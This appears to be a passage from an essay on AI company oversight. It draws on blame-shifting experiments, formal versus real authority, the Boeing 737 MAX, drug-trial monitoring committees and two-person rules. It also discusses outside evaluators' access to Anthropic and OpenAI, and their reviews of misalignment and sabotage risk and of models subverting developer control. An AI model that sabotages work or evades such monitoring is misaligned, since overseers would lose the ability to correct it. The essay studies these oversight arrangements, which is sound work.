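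Oexl and Grossman (2013) removed the fair option that the second player could arguably be blamed for turning down. In the version of the experiment in Oexl's doctoral thesis, 236 people in California played in groups of four, with $20 to divide in each group. The dictator could choose $5 for everyone, or take $9, give $9 to the intermediary and leave $2 for one receiver and nothing for the other. If the dictator passed the decision to the intermediary, the intermediary could choose only which receiver got the $2. In a second version, the intermediary pressed a button and a computer chose at random. A receiver could again pay $1 to destroy up to $7.

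| Experiment | How the unfair division came about | Average loss to dictator | Average loss to second player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartling and Fischbacher (points) | Dictator chose it | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| | Second player chose it | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| Oexl and Grossman, choice between two unfair divisions (dollars) | Dictator chose it | 2.58 | 0.95 |
| | Intermediary chose it | 1.92 | 1.72 |
| Oexl and Grossman, button only (dollars) | Dictator chose it | 2.17 | 1.06 |
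| | Computer chose after the intermediary pressed the button | 1.64 | 1.20 |

The intermediary who chose between two unfair divisions could not help the receivers as a group, but still took some of the blame. The intermediary who only pressed a button took hardly any more blame than if the dictator had decided. A company could put a safety committee in the first position without meaning to, by letting it choose between two launch dates but not refuse the launch. If the model then caused damage, the public might well hold the committee partly responsible.

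### From the laboratory to a company

These players were mostly students who divided small sums among strangers. They drew their roles at random and, in most versions, played once. *Does Delegation Undermine Accountability?*, a later experimental study, objects that such games measure wrongdoing only indirectly, by treating an unequal division as immoral. Releasing a risky model also differs from these games because the harm is uncertain and may be very large, and the managers may sincerely believe that the release is good for the public.

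The receivers also knew exactly who had decided what, which people outside a laboratory rarely know about a company. This uncertainty might make blame easier to shift, because people see only a committee's name on a decision. It could equally make blame harder to shift, if people assume that the chief executive is behind everything. Garofalo and Rott, in *Shifting blame?*, found a case where the tactic backfired. When a spokesperson announced somebody else's unfair decision and there was room to shift blame, receivers punished both the spokesperson and the decider more.

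Delegation doesn't always make outcomes worse. In *Self-selecting into being a dictator*, Ezquerra Guerra and Kujal (2020) let people choose whether to divide money themselves or leave it to an agent. Those who kept the decision gave less than the agents did. This suggests a problem with voluntary safeguards, since the managers most willing to take risks may be the least willing to give up a decision.

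Together, the games are good evidence that people sometimes hand over a decision to avoid blame, and that a new decider with the same interests may change nothing. We can't infer from them how strong that motive is at OpenAI or Anthropic, where managers could have many other reasons to set up a committee.

### Investors and employees with shares

Even a decider who starts out wanting something different may not stay that way. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, takes its title from an argument by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales about companies with many small shareholders. If such a company gives up some profit to avoid harming the public, a bidder can offer to buy the shares for more than their current price, planning to raise profits by dropping the restraint. Shareholders may dislike the plan, but each owns too few shares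 to decide whether the bid succeeds, so each feels little responsibility and sells. Directors who want to keep control expect this and drop the restraint themselves. Many directors also believe that the law requires them to maximise the value of the shares, which leads them to drop the restraint even without a bidder.

As a defence, OpenAI and Anthropic both took power away from shareholders, though in different ways. The *Harvard Law Review* chapter argues that this left in place a larger threat from "superstakeholders", the employees and suppliers who own a stake in future profits and whom the company cannot do without. Engineers can leave together and a supplier of computing power can switch off the servers, whereas an ordinary investor can only sell or complain.

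Employees' financial stakes are large enough to matter. An OpenAI employee's shares almost tripled in value in the year to February 2024, when a share sale valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion. Three months before that sale, the nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman, then reinstated him within days after employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, an investor in OpenAI and its main supplier of computing power.

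The chapter presents its account of this episode as speculation. Employees may have wanted to protect the value of their shares, but they may also have trusted Altman or thought that the directors had behaved badly. The directors clearly wanted something different from the managers, but they could not enforce their decision. What the board itself wanted would have drifted later, when most of those directors were replaced. Of the four factors, pressure from staff and suppliers first lowered *s*, the share of refusals that hold, and may then have lowered *d*.

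Hart and Zingales's original argument becomes more relevant once an AI company lists its shares on a stock market, although a bidder for Anthropic would still have to deal with its trust. After a listing, employees can see every day how a delayed model affects their wealth, but once they're free to sell their shares, they can also make their wealth less dependent on the company.

One remedy would be to tie the shares to safety. Many companies already give executives stock awards that vary in size with results over about three years, and an AI company could base the size on accidents and safety goals. Someone would have to judge the results, and a board that had itself drifted away from safety would be a poor choice. The *Harvard Law Review* chapter suggests an outside body such as Anthropic's trust. Timing is harder to fix, because work done this year may contribute to a disaster long after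 the shares have paid out, and few engineers would accept a wait of ten or twenty years.

Another remedy is to pay people in cash and raise the money with unusual debt. Scholars have proposed bonds that a company needn't repay if it meets its social goals, and low-interest loans that turn into shares if the founders abandon them. Both would make it expensive for the existing owners to drift from those goals. But lenders would have to accept a lower return, and OpenAI has said that even donations and investments with capped profits could not cover its costs.

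### Purpose without pay

A trustee without shares may still hold to a company's purpose because she cares about her reputation, takes her legal duty seriously, or believed in the purpose before she took the post. If these motives are strong enough, drift from that purpose is not inevitable, and it does no harm that she isn't paid to be cautious.

When nobody could punish them or take over the choice, 35 per cent of Bartling and Fischbacher's dictators still divided the points equally, giving up four of the nine points they could have had. A company that wanted a cautious trustee could therefore look for someone like them. The research on companies owned by charitable foundations, reviewed in the *Harvard Law Review* chapter, is also fairly encouraging. These companies tend to be profitable, and some separation between the foundation's directors and the company's managers seems to keep the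 managers' aims from dominating. They do best when the foundation's directors think of themselves almost as owners. According to the chapter, Anthropic's trustees are unlikely to come to feel that way during one-year terms.

The evidence from Gujarat is less encouraging. Auditors there had professional qualifications, a formal duty to report accurately, and licences they could lose for lying. Yet the same firms that reported more honestly under the new system continued to misreport elsewhere. Duflo and colleagues mention evidence that more accurate auditors could charge more, but this value of a good reputation wasn't enough to keep the ordinary reports honest. The comparison is a little unfair to trustees, who don't compete for clients. It fits an evaluation firm that hopes for another contract much better.

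The effect of a legal duty also depends on who can enforce it. According to Anthropic's lawyers, the company and sufficiently large, long-standing groups of shareholders can sue over the trust agreement. These shareholders might sue a trustee whose decision cost them money, but they have little reason to sue one who approved something dangerous and profitable. The duty may still guide a conscientious trustee, but the risk of being sued gives her a reason to approve.

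Selecting generous people may not help, because they do not always act generously on someone else's behalf. Szymczak (2026) paid participants a flat wage to work for a principal and let them make transfers that affected a third party. On average, they took from the third party instead of giving, and those with more prosocial traits gave no more than the others. The principal's contract terms did influence their choices, even though nobody could enforce those terms. An AI company could try something similar at almost no cost by writing down which kinds of release it expects its trustees to refuse. It would matter who drafted the list, since managers could leave out the releases they most wanted to make.

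## Whether the new decider learns the facts independently

A trustee who would refuse a dangerous release can do so only if she recognises that it is dangerous. Almost everything she knows about a model comes from people who work for the managers proposing its release, so she may have the legal right to decide but in practice approve whatever they propose.

### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) provides the standard economic model of this problem. It distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over decisions and depends on who has the information. In the model, an overseer holds formal authority and managers propose projects. Each side may or may not learn what the projects are worth. Some projects would be terrible for one side or the other, so nobody picks one blindly.

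Let *E* be the probability that the overseer is informed and *e* the probability that the managers are. An informed overseer chooses the project she likes best. If only the managers are informed, they propose their own favourite, and she accepts it if their interests are close enough to hers that accepting is better for her on average than doing nothing. If neither side is informed, nothing happens. The managers' choice therefore stands with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*.

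Suppose the overseer is informed 10 per cent of the time and the managers 90 per cent. The managers' choice stands in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 per cent of cases, the overseer makes her own choice in 10 per cent, and in the other 9 per cent nobody knows enough to act. She has all the formal authority but little real authority. OpenAI's directors were in a similar position in 2022, when, according to one of them, they learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter.

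The stakes determine how close the two sides' interests must be. If a good proposal benefits the overseer by *G* and a bad one harms her by *L*, she should approve without knowing the facts only when the share of good proposals is above *L*/(*G* + *L*). That threshold is a half when the harm equals the benefit, and 90 per cent when the harm is nine times the benefit. An overseer who worries about mass deaths should therefore refuse most things she doesn't understand, which would give the managers a strong reason to bring her evidence. This policy is hard to keep up, though, because it also blocks safe releases that she hasn't had time to study.

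Aghion and Tirole also identify a cost of close oversight. The managers benefit from their own investigation only when the overseer is uninformed, because otherwise she chooses for herself. The more she knows, the less reason they have to find things out. Suppose that getting their favourite project is worth *b* to the managers, and that being informed with probability *e* costs them *be*²/2 in effort. The effort earns them (1 − *E*)*eb*, so they do best by setting *e* equal to 1 − *E*. The overseer who is informed 10 per cent of the time then faces managers who are informed 90 per cent of the time, as in the example. More oversight changes the results as follows:

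| Overseer informed | Managers informed | Overseer's choice | Managers' choice | Nothing happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 10% | 81% | 9% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 90% | 10% | 90% | 1% | 9% |

An overseer who raises her chance of learning the facts from 10 per cent to 50 per cent gains control, but in a quarter of cases nobody now knows enough to act, and she may be worse off. If her own choice is worth 1 to her and the managers' choice is worth *α* on average, she gets 0.10 + 0.81*α* at the lower level of oversight and 0.50 + 0.25*α* at the higher one. The lower level is better for her when *α* is above about 0.71, even without counting the effort of the extra investigation.

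This drawback is probably smaller for AI risk than these numbers indicate. Managers will look for profitable products no matter who oversees them. They might look less hard for hazards if outsiders do the testing, or if every hazard they find gives the overseer a reason to refuse. But an overseer who insists on seeing test results can make managers run tests they would have skipped. We can't determine which effect is larger from a model of the search for good projects.

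According to Aghion and Tirole, a subordinate also gains real authority when the superior is overloaded or the decision is urgent. Both conditions apply to a trustee who gets a long technical report a few days before a launch.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

American airlines could not fly the Boeing 737 MAX until the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified it, so the agency had all the formal authority it needed. Two of the planes crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people.

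The FAA has too few engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to check parts on its behalf. By late 2016 it had delegated almost nine-tenths of the certification plans for the MAX to Boeing. An FAA office with a few dozen staff oversaw about 1,500 Boeing employees who did this kind of work. They acted for the regulator, but Boeing paid their salaries and decided their promotions. In Boeing's 2016 internal survey, 39 per cent of respondents perceived possible undue pressure.

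Both crashes involved flight-control software called MCAS, which could push the nose of the aircraft down without a command from the pilots. Boeing first designed it for unusual manoeuvres at high speed, but in 2016 extended it to low speeds and let it move the tail's control surface by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, about four times as far as before. The plane had two sensors measuring the angle of the wings to the oncoming air, but the software relied on only one. In both crashes that sensor gave false readings, and the software repeatedly pushed the nose down.

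The FAA group responsible for pilot training did not know that MCAS had been extended to low speeds. Boeing wanted the group to decide that pilots of older 737s could switch to the MAX without time in a simulator, and had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if simulator training was required. By November 2016, two of Boeing's technical pilots had discovered that MCAS now worked at low speeds. They did not tell the group, which left the software out of its report on training. Boeing admitted this in a 2021 agreement with the US Justice Department. Only one of the two pilots stood trial, and a jury later acquitted him.

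Other Boeing employees had told FAA officials in a different office about the extension, but the people whose decision depended on it didn't know. For the same reason, it isn't enough to ask whether an AI company has informed "the board" or "the regulator" of a risk.

A 2020 investigation by the House of Representatives found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator, and had considered the result catastrophic. At least four Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew of the test, but the investigators found no evidence that anyone had told the agency. This kind of delegation is dangerous for the second condition because, although the FAA appeared to have hundreds of extra inspectors, their findings reached it through the company it was inspecting.

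Congress changed the arrangement in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of systems that can move an aircraft's controls without the pilot, and face penalties if they knowingly withhold it. The FAA must check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates approval of a critical new design feature. The agency also approves each employee who does delegated work and provides FAA advisers for them to consult. Managers may not interfere with those employees, and the law protects staff who report problems.

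The act kept delegation because the FAA still could not do all the work. An expert panel that the act created reported in 2024 that Boeing had made it harder to interfere with these employees but could still retaliate against them, for example through their pay. The act has probably raised the share of dangerous designs that the FAA learns about, though nobody can measure by how much without knowing what manufacturers would otherwise have withheld.

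### Committees that see what the company can't

In clinical trials of new drugs, the overseers often know more than the company, which is the reverse of the usual position. While a large trial is running, neither the company paying for it nor the doctors treating the patients know who is receiving the drug. A data monitoring committee does know, and an outside statistician regularly gives it the results for each group. Its members are usually doctors and statisticians with no financial stake in the drug. They can recommend that the company continue the trial, change it or stop it.

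Pfizer's trial of torcetrapib, a drug that raises "good" cholesterol, enrolled 15,067 people at high risk of heart disease. Half took torcetrapib with a statin and half took the statin alone. On November 30, 2006, Pfizer's chief executive told investors that torcetrapib was one of the most important compounds of its generation. Two days later the committee recommended stopping the trial because 82 people taking torcetrapib had died, compared with 51 in the other group. If the drug had no effect on deaths, a gap that large would arise by chance in fewer than one trial in a hundred. Pfizer stopped the trial at once and abandoned the drug, on which it had spent about $800 million.

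Although the committee had no veto over Pfizer's decision, it had most of the real authority because it alone had seen the results. A company that ignored such a recommendation would have to explain itself to regulators and the trial's ethics boards. The evidence was also unusually easy to interpret, since deaths are simple to count and the patients were randomly assigned to groups.

An AI company can't be kept ignorant of its own model in this way, because its engineers have to study the model's behaviour to build it and will usually know about a problem before any outsider does. The company could still copy part of the design by having an outside group run certain tests and send the results straight to the committee that can stop a release. The managers would then have less opportunity to choose which results the committee sees.

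### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on the risks of its own models. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) considered the company's claim that its models posed little risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims their developer did not intend. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but they thought so mainly because the models' abilities were still limited, rather than because of the company's safeguards or training. They called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

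The reviewers had read an internal version of the report, which contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. Those examples led them to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An outsider who read only the public version would therefore have trusted the monitoring too much, even if every sentence in that version was true.

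Jurkovic and colleagues did not learn the facts very independently, because they relied entirely on a document that Anthropic had written. Anthropic could also have redacted their review or vetoed its publication. It did neither, and they report that they made only minor changes after its feedback and did not change their conclusions. We can't tell from this whether Anthropic would have vetoed a review that found a high risk.

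METR got much more access for its next project, a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that its research had become significantly faster, though less than twice as fast. In a private version of the report, Anthropic put its central estimate just under two but called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speedup factor of 1.97.

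METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. This disagreement matters because companies use such thresholds to decide when to take further precautions. A manager who would rather not take them has a reason to read a borderline figure as just short of the threshold.

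Readers had to take much of this on trust. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster, which is a reasonable worry about a study of how to speed up AI research. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk and disclose that the redactions affected the evidence for them. The public was in much the same position as Aghion and Tirole's uninformed overseer, who has to decide how closely her interests match those of the people who have the information.

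### Outside evaluators inside the companies

Testing a finished model shortly before release misses much of what can go wrong. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, wants evaluators to work inside the companies with the same access as employees. Apollo has an obvious stake in the proposal, but its point about timing is sound.

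On October 15, 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced an arrangement of this kind with METR. Six METR staff received company laptops, desks and the use of internal tools. Their access roughly matches that of Anthropic's own risk teams, and the company encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic has less generous arrangements with its other evaluators, which include the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

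Sam Altman had promised "employee-like access" at OpenAI in September as well. The agreements that OpenAI announced on November 16 with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce are narrower. Apollo will investigate whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning. Transluce will examine OpenAI's internal tests for problems such as deception. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training. The parties have these rights:

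| Evaluator and company | Access | What the company may redact | What the evaluator may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools and conversations with staff, roughly as for Anthropic's own risk teams | Narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture | Its own assessments, without a company veto, and its opinion of any redaction |
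| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data, monitoring systems and approved employees | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Two reports, and an account of how redactions limit them |
| METR at OpenAI | Saved versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run | Confidential information | Its own findings, though OpenAI may ask for a delay |
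| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models, their raw written reasoning, selected tests and safety documents | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Its own report, but no results about models that only OpenAI's staff use |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models in training | Confidential information | Lessons from the work, which is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

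Redaction terms can differ even between the same two parties. For the assessment of how fast Anthropic is moving, METR accepted that Anthropic could remove any non-public information, a much wider right than the one in the table.

OpenAI's terms seem most restrictive about conversations with staff. Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo can't publish what it learns from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose that it declined. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that when an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts the evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale,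 also complained to NPR that no evaluator can read the company's internal Slack messages.

The restriction matters because an evaluator can only ask for a document it knows about. The result of Boeing's simulator test would have been more useful to the FAA than another thousand pages of routine certification papers, but someone had to tell the FAA about it first. Employees can tell evaluators about such evidence, but they will be less willing to do so if the company has to join the conversation.

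OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. Transluce accepts that its access is not "employee-like", but it plans a fuller assessment in early 2027. Mowshowitz thinks that OpenAI chose credible partners and deserves credit for doing this voluntarily, but that it failed to keep Altman's promise. That seems right to me on the published terms. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported in December that Nightingale's researchers believe the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

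More access does not make an evaluator independent. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) says flatly that it is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. However, METR's willingness to question Anthropic's reading of its own threshold is some evidence against the charge that METR will approve anything.

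Gyges's other complaint, that METR has no authority over Anthropic that the company can't take back, is harder to answer. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but a bank can't dismiss its examiners. An evaluator that wants to keep its access faces a mild version of the problem the auditors in Gujarat had, who lost clients if they reported too honestly. Working without pay helps, and Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI for its pilot beyond computing costs and equipment. But access can matter more than money to an organisation whose purpose is to study these models.

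### What information achieves without a veto

None of these evaluators can stop a training run or a release, but managers can still change a decision after learning something new from their findings. Managers may sincerely want to avoid a disaster but have overestimated their own monitoring. In that case no transfer of authority is necessary, because the managers will choose differently once they are informed.

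Some evidence suggests that the reviews at least change what Anthropic writes. In March, METR (2026) published two reviews of a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work, one of the version it first received and one of a version it received three weeks later. It expected Anthropic to update the public report to resemble the later version. In May, METR (2026) expected the same of a section on automated research. Better reports help anyone who has to decide later, but a company can correct its account of a risk and still continue to take it.

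An evaluator's findings can have more effect if they go to someone with the authority the evaluator lacks. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's foundation will receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings. Transluce can also take concerns directly to the committee if OpenAI's executives don't resolve them. The committee can halt a release, and this arrangement gives it information from outside OpenAI's management. Transluce's role resembles that of the outside statistician who reports to a data monitoring committee, except that OpenAI decides which models and tests Transluce may see.

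In the earlier example, an evaluator who reported to the trustee early enough could double the number of dangerous acts the trustee stops. The same reports would change almost nothing if they went only to the chief executive's ally.

Publication works more slowly, through customers, employees, journalists and legislators. NPR reports that METR's findings about research at Anthropic have already led to calls for new regulation. A legislature could eventually bind every company, which no single evaluator or committee can do. But it would probably act long after the decision that prompted the report, and it would have to rely on conclusions whose evidence it may not be able to read.

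Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings have little influence on decisions. OpenAI's pilots have barely begun, so nobody outside the company can yet judge how much they will influence its decisions.

The timing of a finding also limits what anyone can do with it. METR published its review of Claude Opus 4.6 after the public had been using the model for weeks, so a veto over the release would have been no use to it by then. METR counted those weeks without a major incident as part of its evidence that the risk was very low.

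## Two-person rules and vetoes: stopping an act in time

A common way to ensure that review happens in time is to require a second person's approval before an act. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1986) analysed how such rules affect an organisation's mistakes, given that people sometimes accept bad projects and reject good ones.

### The arithmetic of two approvals

Suppose a reviewer approves 20 per cent of bad proposals and 90 per cent of good ones, and the company adds a second reviewer who is just as accurate. If they judge independently and both must approve, a bad proposal passes with probability 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 per cent, and a good one with probability 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 per cent.

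If the second reviewer copies the first reviewer's decision in three-quarters of cases and judges independently in the rest, bad proposals pass 0.75 × 20 + 0.25 × 4 = 16 per cent of the time, which is little better than the 20 per cent with one reviewer.

| Rule | Bad proposals that pass | Good proposals that pass |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 20% | 90% |
| Both must approve, judging independently | 4% | 81% |
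| Both must approve, but the second copies the first three times in four | 16% | 88% |
| Either one can approve, judging independently | 36% | 99% |

The last row describes a company that can take a rejected plan to a second evaluator and rely on whichever answer it prefers. This company lets through more bad plans than a company with only one evaluator.

If five of 100 proposals are dangerous, an independent second reviewer stops 0.8 more dangerous ones on average and blocks about 8.6 more safe ones. She therefore does more good than harm only if allowing a dangerous act is more than about 11 times as bad as blocking a safe one. The threshold is the same for a reviewer who copies the first reviewer's decision three times in four, because copying cuts both effects to a quarter. But she takes up as much of everyone's time as an independent reviewer if she reads the whole file before agreeing.

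### The two-person rule for nuclear weapons

The U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) sets out the best-known two-person rule. In certain zones around nuclear weapons and their critical parts, at least two authorised people must be present during any task. Each must know the task's safety requirements and be able to detect a wrong or unauthorised act promptly. If one does something wrong, the other must immediately try to stop it. The rule allows exceptions for emergencies that threaten people or the security of a weapon, but exercises don't count as emergencies.

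Launching a land-based missile takes more than two people. *The myth of the big red button*, an Air Force article by Wiese, explains that both members of a crew must turn keys and switches at the same time to send one "launch vote", and a launch requires votes from two separate crews. A single crew therefore can't start a war by itself.

The two-person rule is meant to prevent unauthorised launches, not to let crews reconsider a valid order. If one launch centre tries to block an authorised launch, others can override it. The Air Force's screening programme removes people who might launch without an order and, Wiese reports, those "less likely to turn keys when ordered". The Department of Defense's *DoDI 3150.02* (2024) likewise requires measures to prevent deliberate launches except under emergency war orders or when a competent authority directs them.

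During Richard Nixon's presidency, Major Harold Hering, who was training as a missile officer, asked how he could know that an order to launch was lawful and came from a sane president. Slate's *An unsung hero of the nuclear age* (2011) recounts that the Air Force removed him from the class and told him the answer was beyond his "need to know". He appealed for two years and then had to leave the service.

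A crew member is therefore supposed to refuse all unauthorised acts and carry out all authorised ones. In the earlier model, *d* is the share of dangerous acts that the new decider would refuse. It should be close to 1 if a colleague goes rogue and close to zero if the president makes a terrible decision. Similarly, an AI company that required two engineers to approve any copying of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) could protect itself well against a thief on the staff, but the rule would not stop a reckless release ordered by the chief executive.

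The US president needs nobody's agreement to order a nuclear launch, and neither Congress nor the military can overrule the order, according to the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress. Officers may question the order's legality, but this is more likely to lead to consultation and a changed order than to a refusal. One reason for the arrangement is that missiles from Russia could arrive in about 30 minutes, which some analysts think would leave the president less than ten minutes to decide.

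This reason is much weaker if the United States is considering using nuclear weapons first. Some members of Congress and outside analysts argue that the president could then take time to consult Congress, although they accept that this would be impossible during a nuclear attack. The case for a second approval can therefore depend on how the weapon would be used.

### Vasili Arkhipov and submarine B-59

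The most famous story of a second officer preventing a nuclear launch comes from the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. American ships and aircraft were hunting four Soviet submarines near Cuba, each carrying one nuclear torpedo. According to the National Security Archive (2012), a research group that collects declassified documents, the captains had oral instructions to use the torpedoes if an American attack holed their submarines.

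National Geographic's *You (and almost everyone you know) owe your life to this man* retells the popular version of what happened on submarine B-59, while warning that the details are controversial. In that version, three senior officers had to consent to a launch. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, wanted to fire and a second officer agreed, but the third, Vasili Arkhipov, refused.

The witnesses' accounts differ. Vadim Orlov, a signals intelligence officer aboard the submarine, said it was still submerged, with exhausted batteries and suffocating heat, while the Americans dropped explosive charges around it. In the National Security Archive's *Recollections of Vadim Orlov*, Savitsky furiously orders the nuclear torpedo made ready, but then calms down, consults Arkhipov and the political officer, and decides to surface. Orlov doesn't describe a vote or a refusal.

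Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the submarines, placed the crisis after B-59 had surfaced that night. In his account, reported by the National Security Archive (2022), American aircraft with searchlights and guns convinced Savitsky that war had begun. He called for an urgent dive and the nuclear torpedo, but a signalling officer and his equipment blocked the narrow stairway. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling and called the captain back, and the order never reached the torpedo officer.

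Two other men from B-59, the navigator Viktor Mikhailov and a torpedo officer, Anatoly Leonenko, also remembered a crisis on the surface. According to Peace News's summary of Serhii Plokhy's book *Nuclear Folly*, they recalled that Savitsky first ordered the torpedo prepared while the submarine was submerged, then changed his mind. After it surfaced, he went down to the control room and gave the order again, and Arkhipov shouted down to stop the preparations. This contradicts Ketov's claim that the order never got through.

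Ketov was not on board, and Orlov, Mikhailov and Leonenko did not see the exchange on the tower. Arkhipov did, but in his only known public account, from 1997, he left out his own role and never directly discussed using the nuclear torpedo. He confirmed that the aircraft shocked and blinded the captain, who could have ordered a dive without realising that the planes were firing past the submarine.

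The formal rule is also uncertain. Svetlana Savranskaya of the National Security Archive has said two other officers would have had to confirm the captain's order, which supports part of the popular story. But none of these witnesses describes Arkhipov using a veto. He was the brigade's chief of staff, so the captain had reason to listen to him whatever the launch procedure was.

If Ketov was right, Arkhipov helped because he had seen something the captain missed, and because a man stuck on a stairway gave him a few extra seconds. A second officer who was beside Savitsky in the control room and heard only his description of an attack might well have agreed to fire.

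### What happens when a second person checks

Hospitals provide much better data than submarines because nurses do second checks many times a day. In an independent double check, a second nurse works out the drug and dose without hearing the first nurse's answer, while in a primed check she starts out knowing at least part of that answer.

Koyama and colleagues reviewed 13 studies in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019) and rated three as good. Of those, one found fewer errors with double checks, one found no association between double checks and errors, and the third measured only how often staff followed the rule. None of the 13 studies measured whether double checks reduced harm to patients. The reviewers concluded that the evidence was insufficient, which is a weaker claim than saying that double checks don't work.

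In 2016, observers at a children's hospital in Sydney recorded how 298 nurses carried out these checks while giving 5,140 doses. Hospital policy required an independent double check for 3,563 of those doses, but nurses performed one for only 36, or 1 per cent. They performed a primed check for 92.5 per cent, and an incomplete check or none for the rest.

Among the doses that required a check, nurses made 72 errors per 100 doses when the check was done and 71 when it wasn't. After adjustment for differences between patients, nurses and working conditions, the odds of an error were 11 per cent lower with a check, but chance could easily explain that difference, since the data are consistent with anything from a one-third reduction in the odds to a modest increase. Each check took the second nurse 6.4 minutes on average, which added up to about 133 hours of nurses' time a day across the hospital.

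Nurses made fewer errors when they chose to have a dose checked. A second check was optional for 1,577 doses, and nurses asked for one in about a quarter of cases. They made 29 errors per 100 doses with the check and 37 without it, a difference that remained after adjustment. These checks were hardly ever independent either. Nurses may have asked for help when they had a specific doubt, which the second nurse then paid attention to. But the checks were not assigned at random, so nurses who asked for help may also have been more careful in other ways.

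In a small simulation, researchers randomly assigned pairs of nurses to double-check or check singly. Seven of the 21 double-checking pairs caught planted errors, compared with two of the 22 single-checking pairs. The second check seems to have helped, but two-thirds of the pairs doing it still missed the errors. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* describes an older hospital study in which double checks reduced errors from 2.98 to 2.12 per 1,000 medications. The study's researchers doubted that so small a difference mattered clinically.

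The Institute for Safe Medication Practices defends selective use of independent checks in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers From Using Them*. The Sydney data are consistent with that position, but they include so few independent checks that we can learn very little about them. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) identifies practical reasons why nurses skip checks or do them badly, such as interruptions, time pressure and the lack of a second nurse. It also notes that junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior colleague, and that each checker may leave some of the responsibility to the other.

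The political scientist Scott Sagan made a similar argument about nuclear security in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). A guard who knows that others are on duty may be less watchful, and managers may take more risks because they trust the backup. There is also a small chance that each extra guard would help a thief.

With the earlier numbers, one careful reviewer passes 20 per cent of bad proposals. Two independent reviewers do better than that unless each becomes careless enough to pass about 45 per cent. If the second copies the first three times in four, a slight loss of care is enough to remove the advantage, which disappears once each passes about 25 per cent.

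Two people may also cheat together. In *The Collaborative Roots of Corruption* (2015), Weisel and Shalvi had one participant roll a die in private and report the number to a partner, who then rolled and reported too. If the reports matched, each person earned the reported number in euros, so a pair of sixes paid the most. Honest pairs would match in about 17 per cent of rounds, but these pairs reported a match in about 82 per cent. They reported 48 per cent more matches than people who rolled and reported alone.

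Brazen lying fell when the researchers changed either partner's pay so that the two no longer gained equally from a match. A two-person rule at an AI company should therefore work better if the second person gains nothing from a release, which is a reason to be wary of pairing two employees who own shares in the company. Players in the game could not be caught lying, and their lies hurt no identifiable victim, so two engineers would probably be less willing to conceal a dangerous test result than the players were to lie.

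### When nobody answers in time

Giving a reviewer the right to object produces the same result as requiring her approval if she always answers before the deadline. If she sometimes misses it, the choice between the two rules can matter more than how good her judgement is.

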